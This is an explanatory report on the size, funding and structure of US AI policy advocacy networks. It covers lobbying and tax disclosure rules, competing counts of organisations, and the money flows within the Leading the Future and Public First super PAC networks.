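# The size, funding and structure of AI policy advocacy networks

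## Who tries to shape AI policy, and what records they leave

AI policy advocacy is the work of people outside government who try to influence the laws, regulations and official decisions that apply to artificial intelligence. In the United States, those rules come from Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures, and the advocates work for companies, charities, unions, think tanks, trade associations and election committees. No register lists all the advocates, so counting them or estimating their spending requires combining lobbying reports, tax returns, funders' grant lists and election filings. These records were not designed to be used together, and their definitions often conflict.

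### The participants

The companies that build AI models have the most direct stake in AI policy. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance law, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the chief rivals, alongside Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. It also includes firms that supply AI developers, build on their models or invest in them, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, the software contractor Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many companies also pay dues to trade associations, such as TechNet, which lobbies for technology firms, and the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business in general. AI companies, their investors and trade associations, and the advocacy bodies they fund make up the industry network.

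AI companies and their investors do not all want the same rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz fund Leading the Future, an election committee that favours lighter regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the committee also aims to block state AI rules. The usual way to do this is preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws. The Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. This total is a reasonable measure of how much AI money entered politics, but it combines donors on both sides, so it is a poor measure of support for either one.

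The safety network consists of organisations whose main policy concern is severe or catastrophic risk from advanced AI, together with their funders. Two well-known members are the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the Future of Life Institute, which called the same year for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Much of the money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that promotes using evidence and reason to do the most good possible. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum among these donors. Moskovitz gives mainly through Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Public First Action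 is hard to classify because its aims are close to those of the safety network, but an AI company pays for much of its work.

The public-interest groups are civil rights, consumer, labour and digital rights organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, both work on AI, but it is one issue among several for them, so their total budgets are a poor measure of their work on AI. General-purpose foundations such as Ford and MacArthur support groups of this kind. Think tanks such as the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute favour light regulation, based on free-market principles they held long before AI became a political issue. A think tank of this sort belongs in the industry network only if AI companies, their investors or trade associations fund it, regardless of its opinions.

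### Growth since 2022

Before 2022, only a handful of specialist groups worked on AI policy or the risks of advanced AI. They included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, the Future of Life Institute (2014) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2019). Commercial competition and the number of advocates both grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the industry began to spend heavily on politics in late 2024, starting with donations around President Trump's second inauguration. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) reports a record $130 million in AI lobbying in 2025. Sledge (2026) recounts in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and Public First a few months later. Their first general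 election was in November 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI committees lost.

Two rival claims have made the size of these networks a political issue. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors and the groups they fund. The Campaign Legal Center says industry money drowns out the voices of ordinary Americans.

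### Four activities

Advocates do four things that an outsider can try to measure: they carry out research and persuasion (reports, briefings, press work, advertising and training for congressional staff), lobby, make grants to one another, and spend money on elections.

Of the four activities, research and persuasion leaves the fewest records. An organisation that publishes a paper on AI liability files nothing for doing so. If it is a nonprofit, its annual tax return includes the cost in total spending but doesn't list it separately. If it is a company, the public usually sees no figure. The other three activities leave their own records, and what those contain depends mostly on the organisation's legal form.

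### Lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires paid federal lobbyists to register and file an LDA report every quarter. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one contact with a covered official (a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior or politically appointed executive official), and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying firm must register each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists must register, as its own client, once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

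Each LDA report names the client, the lobbyists, the issues, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. It also gives a single sum of money for the whole report, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. A company that lobbied on AI, corporate tax and immigration does not have to divide this sum by issue, so analysts generally fall back on AI-issue lobbying, which includes all lobbying in any report that mentions AI.

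Adding up every lobbying report counts some dollars twice. A company with in-house lobbyists must include in its total what it pays outside lobbying firms and the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. The firms also report those fees as income, and the association reports those dues as spending.

LDA reports also omit some other spending. The Clerk's guidance describes a company that pays one firm to help produce a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company includes the cost of the plan in its LDA report, but not the cost of the advertisements. Charities and trade associations may instead report under tax-law definitions, which include appeals to the public and some state lobbying, so two organisations that did identical work can lawfully report different amounts. The reports also leave out some people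 who lobby. A chief executive who flies to Washington once a quarter will seldom reach the 20 percent threshold. The company reports the cost of the trip but does not list an executive below the threshold as a lobbyist.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checks a sample of lobbyists' reports every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it examined 101 quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and asked the lobbyists for supporting paperwork. GAO estimated that they could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports and every listed lobbyist in 80 percent. About 22 percent of reports may not have properly disclosed government jobs that the lobbyists had previously held. The audit is better evidence that the reported figures are accurate than that they are complete, because GAO samples only filed reports, and the law does not require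 it to look for people who should have registered but didn't, or to establish whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

### Nonprofits and their tax returns

Most advocacy organisations are nonprofits, and the names of the main types come from section 501(c) of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may not support or oppose candidates and may lobby only within limits. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service guide, describes two ways to set the lobbying limit. By default, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of the charity's activities, which the law does not define with a number. Most charities, though not churches or private foundations, can instead choose a formula that lets them spend on lobbying, free of tax, 20 percent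 of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. No more than a quarter of that allowance may go on appeals to the public.

For a charity that spends $5 million a year, the formula gives $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000, or $400,000. The amount reaches its $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had opted for the formula.

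Tax limits on lobbying by charities leave room for other policy work, because the tax definition of lobbying covers only attempts to influence legislation. It generally excludes nonpartisan analysis and testimony that a committee has officially requested. It also excludes meetings with an agency about a regulation, though the same meetings can count as lobbying under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). A charity can therefore employ people full time on AI policy and report very little lobbying to the tax authorities.

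A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit, known in the tax code as a social welfare organisation. Its donors generally can't deduct their contributions. It may lobby without limit to further its purpose, and may also do election work as long as that is not its primary activity. Chung notes that the same freedoms apply to unions, under section 501(c)(5), and trade associations, under section 501(c)(6). The threshold for "primary" is unsettled. The law firm Steptoe writes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has in the past indicated a ceiling of 50 percent of activities, while more cautious advisers suggest 30 or 40 percent. In September 2025 a federal court held the IRS standard unconstitutionally vague, but the ruling covers only the group that sued, and Congress has barred the agency from spending money on a new rule.

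Nearly all these organisations, apart from the smallest, file a version of Form 990, an annual return that the public can inspect. It sets out income, spending and senior staff pay, with an attachment on political activity. Donors are another matter:

- A charity that raises money from the public reports the names of its large donors (generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year) to the IRS, which removes the names from the public copy.
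- A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, has to make its donors' names public.
- A 501(c)(4), union or trade association has since 2020 reported only the size of each large gift. It keeps the names in its own files in case the IRS asks.

The giver's records are more useful than the recipient's. Foundations and other grant-making nonprofits list the organisations they paid, and the amounts, on their tax returns. Some, including Coefficient Giving, also run grant databases on their websites. These are often quicker and more informative than the tax returns, but they are voluntary, and the funder chooses what to include. Regranting complicates both sources, because when one nonprofit passes a grant on to another, the same dollar appears in two sets of accounts.

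Companies and private individuals don't publish such returns. If either gives directly to a 501(c)(4), no tax filing has to make the donor's name public. The size of Anthropic's support for Public First Action is public because Anthropic (2026) announced it.

### Election filings

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, removed the limits on independent spending by companies and unions and on donations to committees that only spend independently. The Federal Election Commission's *Types of nonconnected PACs* lists individuals, corporations, unions and other committees as permitted donors. Most of the money goes on independent expenditures. This is reported spending, usually on advertising, for or against a candidate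 and without coordination with any campaign.

Super PACs must name their donors, which makes them far more transparent than 501(c)(4)s. But the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that their filings do not necessarily disclose where the money originally came from. If a 501(c)(4) gives $5 million to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the people behind the gift can stay anonymous. Campaigners call this dark money. A 501(c)(4) can also buy election advertising itself, but it must report the spending once it passes the FEC's threshold of $250 for an election in a calendar year.

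Many political operations combine the two forms. Axios (2026) describes Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs, an arrangement that has caused confusion about what Anthropic funded. A February 2026 headline read *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), but Anthropic says that neither that gift nor a second $20 million in July can be used to influence the election of any candidate. That restriction means the $40 million should not be counted as election spending. The gifts may still have affected elections, because money that covers a group's staff and polling may free other donors' money for campaigns. Public filings are unlikely to show whether that happened.

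### How late the records arrive

A payment can take anywhere from two days to more than a year to appear in public records. The FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)* requires rapid notices of independent expenditures as well as regular monthly or quarterly reports. LDA reports are due twenty days after the quarter ends. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gave 20 January 2026 as the deadline for the last quarter of 2025. Under the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, a nonprofit has until 15 May to file for the previous calendar year and can get six more months on request. The latest filing deadlines for payments made on 1 July 2026 are as follows.

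| Payment on 1 July 2026 | Where it appears | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC buys a large advertisement about a candidate | FEC notice of independent expenditure | Usually within 48 hours |
| Donor gives to a super PAC that files quarterly | FEC quarterly report | 15 October 2026 |
| Company pays its in-house lobbyists | LDA report, as part of one total | 20 October 2026 |
| Foundation makes a grant | The foundation's annual return | 15 November 2027 |
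| Company gives to a 501(c)(4) | No tax filing that shows the public its name | None |

Election committees also file an FEC report due thirty days after a general election, which for the 2026 midterms meant 3 December. Tax returns are due much later. A nonprofit that opened in January 2026 to influence those midterms, and that keeps its accounts by calendar year, can lawfully file its first return a year after the election.

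## Counting the organisations

Published counts of the organisations active in AI policy in 2025 run from 45 to more than 1,000. Most of that spread comes from what each author chose to count, so a figure means little without its definition. A usable count takes five steps:

1. Fix a boundary rule, a written test that two people could apply to the same organisation and get the same answer.
2. Choose a register to apply it to, such as LDA reports, tax returns or a directory.
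3. Merge subsidiaries and variant names. Waymo is part of Google, and "Google LLC" and "Google Inc." are one company.
4. Date each entry and exit. A careless comparison of lists from 2025 and 2026 would record Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving as a closure and an opening.
5. Report the number together with the rule, the register and the date.

### Three boundary rules

The easiest rule is to count every lobbying client whose LDA report mentions AI. A computer can do the search and anyone can repeat it. But the rule gives the same weight to OpenAI and to a retailer that mentions AI once a year, and it misses every organisation that doesn't lobby the federal government.

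Counting only organisations that work mainly on AI policy comes closer to what most people mean by an AI policy group. It takes judgement, because no register records what an organisation mainly does. It also leaves out Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Civil Liberties Union, which work mainly on other things.

Some authors instead count organisations that share a funder or an outlook. This can reveal connections between legally separate groups. It also includes many groups that do no policy work, and two organisations can share an outlook without any contact.

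The different counting rules produce lists that barely overlap. Lockheed Martin, which lobbies on AI as well as missiles and fighter aircraft, counts only as a lobbying client. A podcast about extinction risk counts only under a rule based on outlook. A think tank that publishes on AI liability but never lobbies counts as a specialist, and may also count under the outlook rule, depending on its opinions and donors.

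### Lobbying clients

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, counted 774 clients that lobbied on AI issues in 2025 (*Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, reprinted by Truthout). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, reported 1,024 in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). Both groups used lobbying disclosures, so the gap of 250 must come mainly from how they searched the disclosures and grouped the names.

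For its 2024 count, OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Public Citizen also searched for a few other terms, including data centres, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. An electricity company that lobbied on power for data centres without mentioning AI would appear only in Public Citizen's total.

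The wider search probably explains less than half of the gap. Tanglis and O'Grady write that 90 percent of the AI-issue lobbyists they found in 2025 had mentioned AI by name. If the same share holds for clients, the extra search terms added about 100 of the 1,024 clients.

Older figures support the same conclusion. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), which did not search for data centres, counted 566 clients for 2023, according to The Hill. The 2026 report, which did search for them, counted 594 for the same year, and OpenSecrets counted 458. Data centres therefore account for roughly 28 of the 136 clients separating the 2026 report from OpenSecrets. Their share was probably larger by 2025, because the number of lobbyists who named data centres rose from 74 in 2023 to 406 in 2025.

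The remaining difference of about 150 clients in 2025 would have to come from merging rules and other differences of method. Public Citizen combined some subsidiaries with their parents, such as Waymo with Google and Red Hat with IBM. Merging lowers a count, so it can explain Public Citizen's higher number only if OpenSecrets merges more names than Public Citizen does. Neither article gives its merging rules in full, so a reader would have to compare the two client lists name by name to find out.

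| Year | OpenSecrets | Public Citizen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 148 | 315 | 167 |
| 2021 | – | 283 | – |
| 2022 | 158 | 304 | 146 |
| 2023 | 458 | 594 | 136 |
| 2024 | 648 | 821 | 173 |
| 2025 | 774 | 1,024 | 250 |

The OpenSecrets figure for 2020 is calculated from its statement that 774 was an increase of 423 percent (774 ÷ 5.23 = 148). *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) gives the figure for 2022. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The 2024 count was 141 percent of the 2023 count, an increase of 41 percent, though the article describes it as a 141 percent increase.

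Both series are flat until 2022 and jump in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. From 2020 to 2025, the OpenSecrets count grew 5.2-fold and Public Citizen's grew 3.3-fold. The most likely reason for the difference is that companies were already lobbying on autonomous vehicles in 2020, which gave Public Citizen's count a higher starting point. The timing of the surge is reliable because it appears in both series, but the estimate of fivefold growth depends on the search terms.

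OpenSecrets' figures also change after publication. Its count for 2023 was 451 in Henshall, 460 in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* and 458 in Tech Edition. Changes this small are harmless, but comparing part of a year with a full year is misleading. Partway through 2024, ABC News reported that the number of organisations had grown "slightly", from 460 to 462, but by the end of the year it was 648.

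### What a lobbying client represents

Few of the 1,024 clients are AI policy organisations in the ordinary sense. Tanglis and O'Grady sorted the companies by industry and counted 200 in software and services, 58 in financial services and 54 in media and entertainment, which includes Meta, Google, Netflix and News Corp. They also found 57 defence companies, some of which are also listed under software. Other clients include hospitals, retailers and electricity companies. The 30 clients with the most lobbyists on AI issues are all companies or business associations, as are 91 of the top 100.

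Some of these clients were lobbying on much the same work before they called it AI. OpenSecrets found that military contractors had applied the term to their existing business. Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder, reported lobbying on a product named "FORTIS AI" in the same filings as submarines and destroyers. Such a company enters the count in the year it changes its wording, although it may have lobbied on the same programmes for decades. Others are new to Washington, such as Shield AI and Applied Intuition, which build autonomous military systems and lobby for programmes that would buy them.

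OpenSecrets also reports that the number of AI-issue clients grew by 64 percent in health care and 96 percent in finance, insurance and real estate between 2023 and 2024, compared with 44 percent overall. Much of the recent growth comes from industries that use AI, whose interests often differ from those of the companies that build it. A hospital group that wants Medicare to pay for AI diagnosis, for example, may have no opinion on whether Congress should regulate frontier models. The total is therefore best read as the number of organisations with some stake in federal AI policy, and is far too large as an estimate of the industry network.

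The count is also incomplete. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a client that writes "energy infrastructure" on its form may well be lobbying on data centres, and keyword searches will miss it. New groups also take time to appear in disclosures. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and Andreessen Horowitz, launched in November 2025 and had not appeared in any lobbying disclosure by February 2026. Once it does, it will add one to the total, even though searches already count many of its members separately.

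The count kept rising in 2026. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Government analysis of first-quarter AI lobbying, which found that more than 100 newcomers had hired lobbyists for the first time. The OpenSecrets count grew by 126 in the whole of 2025, but that figure is net of clients that stopped lobbying on AI, and Bloomberg Government's is not. A full count for 2026 won't be possible until lobbyists file their fourth-quarter reports in January 2027.

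### Specialist organisations

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) lists what he calls non-technical AI safety organisations, which work on governance, policy, advocacy or forecasting. He compiled the list in September 2025 using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then estimated from the organisations' websites how many people worked on AI safety at each. He included only organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it.

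McAleese counts 49 organisations in his text but names 45 in his table, so only the 45 can be checked individually. The 49 is probably more recent, because readers had told him about missing groups and he promised to add some, along with more AI companies.

Seven organisations on the list don't belong in a count of advocates. Three are public bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and DeepMind belong to the industry network. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute work mostly on the present effects of AI on society, which puts them closer to the public-interest groups. Removing these seven leaves 38 organisations. Fewer than 38 work mainly on American policy, because the list is worldwide, with several entries from China and many from Britain and the rest of Europe.

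McAleese's list also misses some organisations. It omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group founded by a former congressman. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) puts the group's staff at 34, which would make it one of the largest on the list. One reader of McAleese's post thought that dozens of organisations with some AI safety work were missing, and another pointed to the absence of Chinese institutes. The safety network therefore plausibly had more than 40 policy organisations worldwide in late 2025, and possibly many more.

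McAleese estimates that the numbers of organisations and staff have each grown by about 30 percent a year. The founding dates in his table suggest that this overstates recent growth in the number of organisations. There was 1 organisation in 2010, 19 by the end of 2020, 25 by the end of 2022 and 45 by September 2025. Growth since 2010 averages about 29 percent a year, but that is measured from a single organisation, and since 2020 it has been roughly 20 percent. Eighteen of the 45 were founded in 2023 or 2024, so growth accelerated after ChatGPT was released.

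Even the lower growth rate is based on inconsistent dates. McAleese lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opened in 2000, under 2024, when he says it ended its technical research and began advocacy. He lists DeepMind under 2010, when the company began, although it had no reason to employ a governance team then. Dating every organisation from its first policy work would move some of the early entries later and make the growth look steeper.

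Omitting closed groups has the opposite effect. McAleese's separate list of technical research groups has a column for the year of closure, which gives 2024 for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, but his policy list has no such column. A policy group that opened in 2017 and closed in 2022 is probably missing from every year, which makes the counts for past years too low and growth since then look faster than it was.

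### From 45 to "hundreds"

David Sacks based his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" partly on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher who has mapped what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem. Roytburg reports that the map contains hundreds of entities, from university labs to nonprofits and blogs. The total is several times McAleese's figure, but the two are compatible because Weiss-Blatt counts many kinds of organisation that he leaves out of his policy list.

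Part of the difference comes from including technical research. McAleese's technical list has about 70 entries, including AI companies, professors' research groups and two individuals. Six organisations appear on both of his lists, so the two lists together have a little under 110 distinct entries. Most of the additions study how AI models work or how to make them safer, and many have no policy staff.

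A broader definition adds still more organisations. *Map of AI Safety v2*, a directory that people in the field made for their own use, has 16 categories, including blogs, newsletters, podcasts, career support and funders as well as governance and advocacy. A count this broad can easily reach the hundreds, and critics of the field did not invent the broad definition. But it counts a newsletter and a lobbying organisation equally, regardless of their influence on legislation.

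Weiss-Blatt argues that the size of the ecosystem is misleading because a small circle of donors pays for much of it. She considers it a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". Both could be partly right, since two groups can depend on the same donor and still disagree about whether to pause AI development. Researchers can use grant records to test the claim about donors, but a count of the entities on a map doesn't show who funds them or whether they coordinate.

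A more thorough attempt began in spring 2026, when MATS, a research training programme, paid a contractor to find every organisation working on AI safety and estimate its staff and spending. He expected MATS to publish the results later that year, and described some of the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. He found many websites for organisations that someone seemed to have started one weekend and then abandoned. Other organisations had several purposes, which made them hard to count. He estimated, for example, that Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, puts between 10 and 25 percent of its effort into AI risk. Counting it as one AI safety organisation would overstate the size of the field, though excluding it would miss some relevant work.

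Networks also complicate the count. McAleese's list includes the China AI Safety and Development Association as an ordinary organisation with an estimated ten staff, but the contractor describes it as a coalition of existing Chinese institutions with no staff and almost no budget. Counting both the association and its members would count the same people twice. It is sensible to record the coalition but leave it out of the total, and to do the same with trade associations when the aim is to count separate interests.

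His examples also suggest that the field is widening. They include the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the economic gains from AI; the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which pays people to develop proposals for redistributing those gains; and the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of psychosis linked to chatbots. None of these groups focuses mainly on extinction. A count that includes every group with "AI safety" in its description will therefore show faster growth than one limited to catastrophic risk.

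### A check from public comments

Federal agencies that are considering a rule usually invite written comments, and anyone can send one. These comments are a separate record from lobbying reports and hand-built lists. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten agencies. They included only proceedings that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

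Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the comments, or 61 percent. The researchers wanted to study evidence, so they removed all submissions shorter than two pages, which included all 8,327 of these. They also removed form letters from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments, which they divided among individuals, companies, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities and government bodies. Companies were the largest group, with 709 comments, or 27 percent.

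Tran and colleagues don't give totals for the other five types, but none can exceed the 709 comments from companies. If trade associations and individuals had each sent 709, companies and trade associations would account for 73 percent of the comments from organisations (1,418 of 1,955). That is the highest possible share, and the true one is probably lower. In Public Citizen's lobbying data for 2025, business clients account for 82 percent of all pairings of a lobbyist with a client. The two measures differ, and large companies raise the lobbying figure by hiring dozens of lobbyists each, but the comparison still suggests that lobbying reports understate how many universities, charities and other non-business organisations try to influence AI rules. A comment costs little to send, whereas an organisation appears in LDA reports only after its spending passes the registration threshold.

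This check has its own weaknesses. Tran and colleagues used an AI model to merge name variants and assign each organisation to an industry, and the model was right 84 percent of the time in a test on 100 organisations. Removing form letters also hides some organised advocacy. If a union or artists' group persuades 2,000 members to send the same letter, almost none of that political work appears in the final 2,664.

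## Mapping how the organisations are built and connected

In a count of organisations, Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission are three groups, although Leading the Future supplies nearly all the money that the other two spend. Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition also count separately, although Microsoft is a member of the coalition. To find out which organisations act separately, a researcher has to map the network by listing the organisations and recording the links between each pair.

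### Four kinds of link

Two organisations can be linked by common control, funding, shared staff or board members, or joint campaigns. Each kind of link needs its own column in the records, with a date and a source, because some are much stronger evidence than others. For example, a shared director makes contact between two groups almost certain, but groups can sign the same letter without ever having spoken.

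| Link | Where to look | Good evidence that | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | Tax returns, election registrations, company records | The same people can decide for both groups | How closely they supervise each one |
| Funding | Grant lists, election filings | The funder likes the work and could stop paying for it | Whether the funder gives instructions |
| Shared staff or board members | Staff pages, tax returns, lobbying reports | Information passes easily between the groups | Whether either group directs the other |
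| Joint campaign | Open letters, lists of a bill's supporters | The groups agree on that issue | Whether they agree on anything else |

Election filings list each donor's employer, so personal gifts can easily be mistaken for company funding. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a campaign finance tracker, lists $3,154,900 under Anthropic's name. All of it came from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The tracker's page on the rival network, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, attributes $25 million to an AI company, but the money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. A map of funding links should show these personal gifts as coming from the donors, with their employers noted as context.

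In election law, "coordination" mainly means planning spending with a candidate or party, so two super PACs can legally share a strategy, a donor and an office. Evidence that they do helps to show whether they are really one organisation.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, and it sits at the top of its network. It had bought no candidate advertising of its own by the end of April 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Instead it passes money to affiliates:

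- American Mission, a super PAC that supports Republicans.
- Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats.
- American Mission Florida, a state committee that has backed Byron Donalds for governor.
- Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs advertisements on issues.

Citation Needed lists one more affiliate, Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising only in mid-October 2026, and the tracker shows $2.5 million of spending but no donations. The committee must have had money to spend, so the lack of recorded donations probably reflects filing dates.

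Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025, American Mission five days later and Think Big on 15 October. The two affiliates' websites have almost the same mission statement, with the party changed. By the time of the complaint, each affiliate had received $10 million from Leading the Future. The Campaign Legal Center mentions only one other donation to each: $250,000 to American Mission from a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and $500,000 to Think Big from the investor Ron Conway.

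Splitting the network by party lets the same donors make opposite appeals. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI, and a voter who saw one would have had no obvious reason to connect it with the other or with AI policy.

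The last layer consists of two companies. American Mission paid 94.4 percent of its reported spending to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, and Think Big paid 96.8 percent to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, and both give the address of a mail centre in Nevada. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside Leading the Future's network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of work, including, in Lantern's case, polling, research, direct mail and television advertising.

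The Campaign Legal Center alleges that the companies are fronts that hide who did the work. Its argument depends on a 1983 FEC opinion that allowed Walter Mondale's presidential campaign to report payments to its media firm without listing the firm's subcontractors. The FEC relied on the facts that the firm was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, had negotiated the contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Summit Ridge and Lantern seem to fail the last test. Their shared registration date is also good circumstantial evidence that people connected to the network set up both companies. But public records don't show who owns or works for them, so the Campaign Legal Center can only infer that they lack independence.

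The law on when a committee must name its subcontractors is not fully settled. The FEC has penalised committees for hiding payments in this way, including a Senate campaign that paid a phone-bank company through another vendor because the company had links to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners said they had voted to dismiss a complaint against MAGA PAC partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the company it paid directly was a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center thinks this misreads the law, and was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed its complaint about the AI super PACs in May 2026.

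Payments of this kind continued. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies by late October. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC looks for illegal coordination with candidates partly by checking whether a campaign and an outside group use the same vendor, and nobody outside the network can make that check when the vendor's name is missing.

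### Public First

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, heads the Public First network and funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded Public First Action and leads Jobs and Democracy. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values.

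The table shows the main transfers in both networks. Most of the figures come from Koltai's reading of FEC filings just before the election. The figure for the gift to Build American AI comes from the news site NOTUS, the figure for the gift to American Mission Florida from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and the figure for the gift to Latino Victory Fund from Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

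| From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | $20 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | $20 million |
| Leading the Future | Build American AI | $5 million (2025 only) |
| Leading the Future | American Mission Florida | $3 million (first quarter of 2026 only) |
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.4 million |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values PAC | $7.9 million |
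| Public First Action | Latino Victory Fund | $2 million |
| Public First Action | Public First PAC | $1 million |
| Public First PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | $4 million |
| Public First PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | $300,000 |

Only the super PACs have to name their donors, so what the public can see depends on which way money flows between the organisations. Public records list Leading the Future's backers but not the people behind Public First Action's gifts to its super PACs.

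The online AI policy publication Transformer criticised this arrangement in an April 2026 article, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It pointed out that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The nonprofit had by then given its super PACs at least $5.5 million. Its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million came from people who had chosen to stay anonymous.

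Public First Action replied that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who appears in one super PAC's filings because he gave it $500,000 directly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Transformer accepted that it is not uncommon in Washington. It also found that the rival network is not fully open about its funding. Build American AI almost certainly has unnamed donors, and Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate company.

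The criticism has grown stronger since April. By the election, Public First Action had sent $24.3 million to its own super PACs and $2 million to Latino Victory Fund. If it kept to Anthropic's conditions, at least $26.3 million of election money came from other donors, about whom the public knows almost nothing. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction on election spending only when a reporter asked about the rules for government contractors, about two months after announcing the gift.

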